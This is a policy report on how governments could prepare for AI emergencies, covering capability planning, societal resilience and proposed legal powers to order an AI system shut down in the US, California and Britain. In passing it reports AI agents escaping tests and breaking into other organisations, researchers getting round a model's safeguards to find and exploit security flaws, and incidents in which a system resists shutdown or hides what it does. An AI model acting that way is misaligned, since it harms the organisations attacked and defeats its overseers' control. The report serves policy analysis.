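The team's pilot rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and team members gave the ratings themselves. A full grid would need thousands of expert judgments, far more than the team had time to collect.

Within those limits, 12 of the 13 capabilities needed preparation in advance because a government could not improvise them in time. This problem was worst in the loss-of-control and concentration-of-power scenarios. Existing institutions could handle more of the biological and cyber scenarios, presumably because governments already have health and cybersecurity agencies.

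Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions at home and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. But when the team counted only the scenarios in which a capability stopped the crisis, containing a deployed model ranked first with 32%, and mobilising institutions had just 4%. Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario, while containment helps in fewer scenarios but by much more.

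The team therefore makes two low-cost recommendations. Governments should name a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis, and they should check which working relationships they already have with AI companies, their suppliers and foreign regulators. Mengesha and colleagues cite a Chatham House study that found officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, although the networks would have been more useful if built beforehand.

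In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were rated indispensable. The team concludes that a government holding only some of them "may effectively hold nothing", which is a strong conclusion to draw from so few ratings. Nobody has rated the other 52 capabilities, and a different 13 might have produced a different picture. With two ratings at most, it is also hard to tell whether independent experts would agree about what is indispensable. "Deployable" refers to a generically competent government, so the pilot cannot show how ready Britain or the United States is. The team admits that the ratings are informed guesses where no state has ever acted, and it treats its specific ranking as tentative.

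The results are also limited because the team preferred scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harm. This preference suits emergency planning but leaves less room for the gradual losses of control that worry Boudreaux.

The method also sets no triggers, so officials can use it to decide which capabilities to hold but not when to start building one they have put off. Mengesha and colleagues left triggers out deliberately and call this "a real limit". They still want governments to revisit the library at signposts agreed in advance, so that it does not go out of date like the American one.

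### Resilience as part of AI strategy

Not all general capabilities belong to the government. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a whole society's ability to absorb AI failures could give its country an advantage. Jackson builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways with little slack between them. Companies and governments are now putting AI agents into such systems, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a regular part of life.

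A country's net gain from AI is the benefit it receives minus the damage it suffers. Jackson contrasts the usual picture, a sprint to build the most advanced AI, with the marathon that follows, when the benefits and damage accumulate year after year. In his illustration, a country that gets the technology later but suffers 5% less damage eventually overtakes the leader.

How much resilience matters depends on how bad the accidents are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each gain 100 a year from AI. The leader loses 90 a year to accidents and keeps 10. Its rival starts two years later but loses 5% less to accidents, so it keeps 14.5 and catches up about six and a half years after the leader started. If the leader lost only 10 a year, the same 5% advantage would take more than 360 years to close the gap. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in the milder futures, where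 it mainly protects margins. The illustration also assumes that resilience costs nothing. His argument is therefore strongest for a country that expects frequent and expensive AI accidents, while for others resilience is more like insurance. Nobody can forecast how frequent or expensive the accidents will be.

Many of the measures he proposes would help whatever form the accident took. People who let an AI agent manage their money could keep a second account that the agent cannot touch. Firms could cap how many orders an agent may place in an hour. Operators of power grids and other infrastructure could keep the ability to run their systems without AI, and data centre operators could learn to isolate one customer's misbehaving system without switching off the whole building. This last measure would be especially useful in an emergency, because it would make containment much less disruptive.

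*The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by retired US Special Forces officer George Franco, adds a reason to spread these abilities around the country. The United States normally sends help from unaffected regions to the one in trouble, but an AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once, leaving each to rely on its own stocks of medicine, fuel and food. Franco also suggests that poor planning for manual operation was a key lapse when ransomware disrupted the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline, in 2021.

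Companies may not build all this on their own. Jackson recalls a worry from the years after September 11 that a firm would not pay for protection if the failures of less careful firms connected to it could still harm it. The same concern applies to AI agents that act across many companies' systems, so some of the work would probably fall to governments or industry groups.

### The reply from specific planners

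The British experience can also support the case for plans for specific dangers. The government repeatedly stated in risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 that Britain had a national contingency plan for SARS, which is caused by a close relative of the COVID-19 virus. Hallett asked for the plan, but the government never produced it. She received only interim plans belonging to individual health agencies, and is not satisfied that a UK-wide plan ever existed. A proper plan would have had to consider quarantine, contact tracing and border controls. On this reading, Britain's problem was too few specific plans, and its general capabilities did not make up for the missing SARS plan.

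The American list supports part of the reply too. All five of its prevention capabilities were specific to terrorism, and the overlap lay mostly in protection, response and recovery. A collapsed building needs the same rescue teams whether a bomb or an earthquake brought it down. Many consequences of an AI emergency are similar, since a hospital without power needs generators whatever caused the blackout. But somebody also has to deal with the cause. Jackson observes that a power cut caused by AI might look much like one caused by a thunderstorm but would be a different job to fix.

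Even the pilot gives some support to those who favor planning for specific scenarios. The only capabilities that the most extreme scenarios required and the less extreme ones did not were ways to contain computing power, models, their deployment and infrastructure, which are hardly general. If a loss of control does require 12 capabilities at once, a government that first buys the most widely useful ones could spend for years without being able to stop an escaped system. To do that, it would have to assemble all 12, decide who does what and rehearse the response, which amounts to writing a plan for loss of control.

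Mengesha and colleagues say their method supplements such plans rather than replacing them, which is the more defensible position. Coordination, backup systems and emergency supplies are worth having first because they are comparatively cheap or useful in ordinary disasters. They help least in the emergencies that most worry the RAND team, in which responders must find and contain a particular AI system. Containment also differs from search and rescue because the system usually belongs to a company, which may object. Trained staff and a well-rehearsed procedure would not settle whether officials have the right to override the company.

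## The case for a legal power to order a shutdown

Supporters of a shutdown power argue that a company may refuse to switch off an AI system because it would lose money and customers. If officials think the system is too dangerous to leave running and the company disagrees, a government without legal authority can only ask it to act. Supporters therefore want a law that lets the government issue a shutdown order, which is a binding instruction to limit, suspend or switch off an AI system.

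Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models, but it relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says this does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". Nobody knows how often they would differ in an emergency. A developer would probably switch off a system that was plainly attacking hospitals, but would be more likely to refuse if the evidence were ambiguous and the shutdown expensive. An order might also help a company that was willing to act, by letting it tell angry customers that it had no choice.

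American supporters add that their government already stops AI systems when it feels it must, using laws meant for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let people use it to find security flaws and learn how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) calls this an awkward use of an export law.

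The episode weakens the claim that the United States cannot compel a halt, since officials took two leading models offline without a shutdown law. But the export law they used was poorly suited to the purpose. Officials targeted foreign users but cut off everyone, and a rule about who may use a model would do little if the model itself were misbehaving.

A company also has to be able to switch its system off. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, says that no American law guarantees this. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. That is strong support for a duty on companies, but it does not measure support for letting officials decide when to shut a system down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, argues that the duty would be good for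 business, because developers who can stop their agents will win customers and move into riskier markets. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), contains both the duty and the power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Otherwise the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a stronger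 position, because House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, have elected him to their fourth most senior post.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) targets the largest companies. It covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through a website or a software connection, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

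The cloud-price test treats a company that owns its chips the same as one that rents them. But computing gets cheaper, so a system that costs $100 million to develop today may cost less than the threshold in a few years. The revenue test excludes a start-up that has built a dangerous model but sold little of it. Read literally, it might also exclude a large company's newest model, because that model earned nothing the year before. The Department of Homeland Security could fix some of these problems when it updates the definitions, which the bill would require within 90 days of becoming law and every year after that.

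Also within 90 days, the department would have to issue rules requiring companies to be able to:

- stop the system from running;
- cut off users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky;
- shut the system down altogether.

In writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher similarly advises escalating gradually and comparing the harm from a measure with the harm from the incident.

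An emergency would then go through these steps:

1. The company learns of an incident, which roughly means that a system resists shutdown, hides what it is doing, pursues goals nobody gave it or does very great unintended harm. The company has 15 days to report it.
2. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that an incident has occurred.
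3. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
4. The company carries out the order, preserves the model weights and the records of what the system did, tells users how the order might affect them and confirms to the department that it has complied.
5. The department checks this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. It also has to report to Congress on the incident and the order.
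6. The company can petition the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal.
7. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order within 60 days of its issue.

If the Secretary issued an order at noon on 1 March, the company would have until noon on 3 March to petition and would get an answer by 8 March at the latest. It could go to court until 30 April without petitioning the Secretary first. The system would stay off unless the Secretary or the court decided otherwise. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for an order.

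Preserving the weights keeps the evidence intact so investigators can work out what went wrong. It also makes a shutdown order easier to reverse, which matters if officials have to act before they are sure.

A company that breaks the rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions, which includes defying an order. A company at the bill's revenue threshold, earning $500 million a year from a system, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine could be almost 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning more than about $7.3 billion a year would take in more each day than it could be fined. The department can only impose fines after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, which would probably take longer than the emergency. For the biggest companies, the more serious threat is therefore likely to be a lawsuit,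 because the department can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to enforce the order.

The bill is weaker at getting information to officials quickly. The developer in the earlier hypothetical case called the government within hours, but the bill would have allowed it to wait 15 days. The department cannot order a shutdown over an incident it has not heard about. The bill also gives the department no power over a cloud provider that only rents out the machines running an escaped copy.

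Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the problems with Anthropic's models, but it does not fit either event well. An incident has to happen outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents entered another company's systems, but OpenAI could reasonably disagree. In Anthropic's case, researchers had reported a way around the safeguards. A reported weakness is probably not yet an incident under the bill, so Commerce might have had to rely on its export law again.

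### Stopping a model before release

Other proposals in Congress would let officials intervene earlier. The news outlet Transformer compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much else they require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
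- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

Blocking a model before release is less disruptive than shutting it down afterwards, because no hospital or bank depends on it yet. Officials would also have more time to decide, but they would have to judge the model on its test results alone. A shutdown order can rest on what a system has done, but by then some of the damage has happened. A government would probably want both powers, partly because a rule about release would do little about a model that escapes during testing, though evaluators inside the company might notice the escape early.

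Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, while the Kill Switch Act would give the department 90 days to write its rules. Both periods are long compared with the hours in which an emergency might unfold.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that goes further than an emergency power. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban is meant to prevent an emergency, so it would not replace a shutdown order for systems already in use.

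Federal law could also limit what states do. The original FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill by Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would preserve more protective state laws, and Transformer found that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. This matters most to California, where many of the leading companies are based.

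### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large AI developers to be able to shut down their models fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The technology journalist Fiona Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face had all criticised the bill. Opponents called it a threat to innovation and said that some of its requirements were technically infeasible.

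Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that his executive order told two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. He wanted advice on how to require a kill switch, bring outside evaluators into AI companies and make companies report more kinds of loss of control. The order itself does not give anyone the power to shut down an AI system.

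The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check companies at every stage from training to deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

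California's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). Under the federal bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order even if the company was already cooperating. The California version is easier to defend as a limited power, but it could slow the response. A slow or incompetent company might insist that it was doing its best, and officials would have to decide when delay amounted to refusal.

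California's plan is stronger on preparation than the federal bill, the Kill Switch Act, because someone would check the shutdown protocols before an emergency. The federal bill would let the department investigate a company at any time but require a check only after a shutdown order, so a company might not discover until the middle of a crisis that its off switch did not work.

The report's proposals are still recommendations. Newsom has presented them as a blueprint for state legislation, and in September he suggested a special legislative session on AI. He leaves office in January 2027, so a successor may have to decide whether to sign any resulting bill. Two related measures are already law. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. These assessors and auditors could check a shutdown protocol,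 but neither law includes a power to order a shutdown.

According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, a proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission that could issue emergency orders to deal with imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay a company's plans to expand what its AI can do. Because the harm need only be imminent, officials could act before it occurred. Under the Kill Switch Act they would have to wait for an incident, though some incidents, such as a system resisting shutdown, need not have hurt anyone.

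### Britain's missing "power to stop"

The Commons committee wants the British government to have a similar power. *Guardrails for growth*, published on the same day as California's report, identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. One is the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment ("Power to stop"). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked for similar powers in 2025, but the idea now has the backing of a cross-party committee of MPs.

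Even with a shutdown power, ministers might not know when to use it, because the British government has no statutory right of access to models and incident reporting is not mandatory. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that a shutdown could not undo, such as the publication of a model's weights.

The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, which had not formally replied by early December. In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated them by law, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

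Reynolds was talking about regulation in general, but his worry would also apply to a shutdown power. A company might hesitate to launch in a country where ministers could switch off its product, though compulsory tests for every model would probably deter it more than a power reserved for rare emergencies. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

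The table shows who could order what if these proposals became law. None of them had by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Who would decide | What they could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | Limits, suspension or shutdown after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed revision of a House bill | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Blocking a dangerous model |
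| MONITOR Act | Senator's proposal | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Blocking a dangerous model; limits on the growth of capabilities |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendation to California's governor | The state of California | Immediate shutdown in an emergency; a cap on self-improvement |
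| *Guardrails for growth* | Recommendation to the British government | British authorities | Restricting or halting deployment |

### A sceptical panel

Experts have not always been enthusiastic about compulsory measures. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar questioned 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy over three rounds in January and February 2025. The participants assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures for desirability, feasibility and potential to make developers reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They were not very optimistic about any category, and they grew more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds.

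They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. Mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors came out as the least promising. The study's main findings do not single out a shutdown order, and government restrictions are probably the closest match.

The result is a limited warning for supporters of a shutdown power. The panel was small, and it answered more than a year before the incidents that led to the Kill Switch Act and California's report. It was also asked about preventing catastrophes, while a shutdown order mainly limits one that has already started. An expert could reasonably think that compulsory audits would do little to make developers careful and still want someone to be able to stop an out-of-control system.

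The panel's political forecast has been more accurate so far. Participants thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on the states and on voluntary measures. Nearly two years later, Congress has several bills before it, but none has become law.

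## The case against broad emergency powers

Sceptics think an emergency power over AI could be more dangerous than many of the emergencies officials would use it for. Many of them were already involved in an older American debate about presidential power, in which libertarians at the Cato Institute and civil liberties lawyers at the Brennan Center for Justice often agree. They generally want to limit emergency powers, and few call for abolishing them. They object to broad powers, which let officials decide what counts as an emergency, how to respond to it and when it is over.

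### Emergency powers without an emergency

Kevin Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make emergency powers normal before any emergency has occurred. Anyone can check for a flood by looking at the river, but an AI catastrophe is still a forecast, so an official can invoke emergency powers by describing what might happen. If no catastrophe follows, the official can claim the powers prevented it.

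Possibilistic planning, which means preparing for whatever could happen, imposes little burden when the preparation is a hotline or a drill. But almost any disaster "could happen", so that phrase would exclude very little as a legal test for shutting down a company's product. The public might also welcome drastic action. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

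American presidents already have many emergency powers. Gene Healy, in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, told senators that the Brennan Center had identified more than 130 that a president can invoke after declaring a national emergency, most with little more than a signature. Presidents long used these powers sparingly. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five declarations before 2019, excluding those under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use mainly for sanctions. All five followed sudden events, such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina.

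In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the southern border. Illegal crossings were near a 40-year low, and Congress had repeatedly refused the money. Trump said, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster."

Conservatives as well as liberals now complain about the trend. The law professor Michael McConnell argues in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that executive power has only expanded since September 11. Somin (2026) reports in *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers* that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in a speech to a situation in which "everything is an emergency". The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin call many emergency powers "near-blank checks" in a chapter that Legal Theory Blog summarises in *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

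The record supports Frazier's conclusion better than his explanation. Loosely limited powers worked tolerably for decades because presidents held back, but a single president, Trump, was able to end that custom. By Goitein's account, he did so to get around Congress, not out of fear of a speculative danger. If that is a guide, an official who abused an AI shutdown power might well be pursuing a quarrel with the company rather than overreacting to a frightening forecast.

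The export controls on Anthropic's models fit Frazier's warning better, since no catastrophe was under way when the Commerce Department ordered them on 12 June 2026. But they ended within the month, so they did not become a permanent emergency measure.

### Time limits

Reformers want emergencies to have expiry dates, because a declared national emergency can now last for years unless the president or Congress ends it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes that Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency despite President Biden's opposition. But Biden chose not to veto the resolution. Overriding a veto would have required a two-thirds majority in both houses.

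The reformers would reverse this default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to continue it. The Cato Institute proposes a limit of 20 days or a similarly brief period. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have set the limit at 30 days. It cleared House and Senate committees in December 2024 with one vote against, but nobody had reintroduced it in the next Congress when Schmidt wrote *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin 2026) urges Congress to begin adding limits now. Somin and Braver also want short deadlines and closer court review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

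These limits would do little about a short shutdown. An order of 12 June would have lapsed on 2 July under Cato's limit and on 12 July under the ARTICLE ONE Act, but the department withdrew its controls before either date. The limits probably would not have applied anyway, because the department relied on export control law rather than a declared emergency.

A shutdown order needs a limit measured in days, since a company could lose many of its customers after even a week offline. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit, and adding one would be an easy improvement. Officials could renew an order if the danger persisted, but they would have to justify it again.

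### Who acts, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it unclear who would use them, what they would shut down and when that would be justified. The June order had the same fault. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. The lack of clear rules is also an argument for a well-drafted shutdown law, because officials can already halt a model and will keep that vaguely defined power if Congress does nothing.

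Supporters have tried to answer the complaint with definitions. One of the most detailed is British. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked on it with a campaign group that tells the story in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), ministers could gain "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

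1. something had compromised the security or operation of a computer network that the bill covers;
2. the use or operation of an AI system in a data centre had caused this or contributed to it;
3. the result was a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or large-scale harm to human life.

This test would exclude a chatbot that gave bad advice. It would also exclude a forecast, because the test requires that someone's network already be compromised. That requirement answers much of Frazier's worry about powers without an emergency.

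The amendment is looser about what can be shut down. If criminals got a chatbot's help with the code they used to black out a region, a minister could order the chatbot shut down because it had contributed, even though the criminals would already have their code. The minister could even shut down a whole data centre, and the text does not expressly limit shutdowns to the system that caused the trouble. The amendment is also imprecise about who decides, because it gives the power to "the Secretary of State", which in British law can mean any of several cabinet ministers.

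The Kill Switch Act does better here, since it names a single official and covers only the biggest companies. But a narrow law restrains officials only if they cannot use a broader one instead, and the Commerce Department would presumably still have its export controls. Congress could make the new law the only route to a shutdown, but officials might then have no lawful response to an emergency that its drafters did not foresee.

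### Harm to people who depend on the system

A shutdown also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. The June order cut Britain off from Anthropic's newest models "without any warning", according to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*. Four days after the order, the MP Chi Onwurah cited it in the Commons as a reason to worry that foreign decisions could derail the government's digital plans (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

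Emergency orders could do more damage in the future as companies build more of their services on other companies' models. A-Team Insight warns that without a map of which services depend on which systems, authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling services far beyond the original incident. Shutting down a data centre would be especially indiscriminate, because the same building might hold a hospital's records and a bank's payment system.

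The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and treats a compulsory switch as a danger in itself. That is an exaggeration, but a switch does give attackers a target. In the June debate, an MP recalled that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which could have disabled their public transport. Sobel's amendment would require data centres to install any equipment needed to carry out a minister's order, and secure channels for receiving the order. Someone who broke into those channels might be able to turn off much of Britain's computing.

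Supporters reply that officials need not start with a full shutdown, and the Kill Switch Act allows milder measures. A-Team Insight recommends containment in layers, which requires firms to keep inventories of their AI systems and of what relies on them. Sobel's amendment would require data centres to hold regular emergency exercises, which might expose forgotten dependencies before a real order did.

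Graduated measures answer the objection for most incidents. They help least when a system is resisting, because it can use the time that officials spend on milder steps. Supporters of broad powers can fairly add that a hospital also suffers if a dangerous system stays on, though nobody can say in advance whether that harm would be greater than the harm from shutting the system down.

Compensation might make some shutdowns fairer, and Sobel's amendment would let the High Court order it. But the right to apply would belong to the operator or provider, so the amendment provides no specific remedy for a hospital that lost its service.

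### Courts and legislatures

Defenders of emergency powers often rely on courts to catch abuses. A group of scholars answered critics who had accused them of favouring autocratic rule in a post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. They said their framework was a test for judges and would operate only in democracies where courts actively review emergency measures and clear sunset provisions limit them.

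Neither of the AI proposals fully meets that standard. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company's system could stay off indefinitely while the company waited for a court ruling. Sobel's amendment gives operators a right to go to the High Court when ministers enforce the duties on data centres, but does not extend that right to the shutdown order itself. A company could still seek judicial review, in which judges mainly ask whether a minister acted lawfully and rationally, rather than whether the minister was right.

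Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, has proposed fuller appeals under the cyber security bill. His amendment, in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let a tribunal reconsider a decision on its merits and replace it. It covers fines and formal findings that someone has broken the rules, but not the minister's original order.

A ruling months later could still discourage the next minister from misusing the power, but it would do little for a company that had already lost its customers. A hearing within a few days, while the order stayed in force, would protect the company better without slowing the response.

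Duties to report to the legislature work faster. Sobel's amendment would require the minister to give Parliament the reasons for an order within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Under a similar rule, Congress would have had an explanation of the June order by 19 June. Officials who must defend each use of emergency powers in public have a reason not to use them routinely. But the legislature must also be able to act on what it learns. Congress knew about the border wall and had refused to fund it, and the president declared the emergency anyway.

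### Britain's refusal

None of these safeguards answers the objection that the British government raised in September 2026. By then 11 MPs supported Sobel, according to Computer Weekly, and Clement-Jones was pressing for a kill switch in the House of Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*).

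The UK government opposed a "kill switch" for dangerous AI because, a spokesperson said, blocking access to models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC's report of this. The BBC added that the proposal could still progress through Parliament but was unlikely to become law because the government opposed it.

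Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also doubted that a British switch would protect people much, saying they would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". His reason resembles the government's, but it implies a far more alarming future than the Cabinet Office described.

The government's reason is a good one if the aim is to stop a dangerous model from existing, because a British order cannot reach a copy in Texas. The Prime Minister's Office has since called for international agreement in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The reason is much weaker for an emergency inside Britain. If AI agents were attacking hospitals from a British data centre, cutting them off would help the hospitals even if the same model kept running abroad. Similarly, Britain can seize counterfeit medicines on sale at home even though it cannot stop people from making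 them in other countries.

The government seems to accept this in another part of the same bill. Its amendments, which Baroness Lloyd tabled in the Lords, would let a minister ban providers of essential services from using a particular vendor's products or services. The minister would have to consider the ban necessary and proportionate to a national security risk. On a plain reading, the vendor's services would include an AI model used over the internet. The power is narrower than a kill switch, because the model would keep running for everyone else.

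It also includes several safeguards that sceptics ask for. The minister would normally have to consult the vendor, publish a notice and report to Parliament every year. In urgent cases the minister could make regulations specifying who is subject to such orders without Parliament's prior approval. Those regulations would lapse after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both houses approved them.

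The time limit is weaker than it looks, because a lapse would not undo anything already done under the regulations and the minister could make new ones. On national security grounds, the minister could also withhold the reasons for an order or forbid the recipient to reveal that it exists. Frazier's worry about emergency powers becoming routine applies at least as well to these less visible orders as to a national shutdown, which everyone would notice.

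## What the United States has put in place

American officials have prepared for AI emergencies mostly by asking companies to cooperate. Federal policy rests on a strategy document, an executive order and a voluntary agreement with six companies, while the laws that require AI developers to report incidents are state laws. To respond well, a government needs a plan, a lead agency, early reports and staff who understand the technology. The United States has some of each, spread across many agencies and two states.

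### What became of the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of the plan is about speeding up AI development, but a short passage deals with AI systems that fail. It contains three main commitments:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, would work with industry to bring AI into the standards, best practices and equipment of incident response teams.
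- The Department of Homeland Security and other agencies would add AI to the playbooks, or step-by-step instructions, that federal agencies follow in a cyber incident. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes these.
- The department would also set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another about threats.

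Four months later, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) reviewed the plan in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They liked its commitments but called it a "high-level blueprint" that left open who had the authority to carry it out.

The update to the playbooks was still pending at that point. One half covers software flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and the other covers confirmed or suspected malicious activity. Neither half would cover an AI system that malfunctioned without being attacked. Egan and colleagues therefore wanted a federal definition of "AI incident" that covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI failures that threaten infrastructure or national security.

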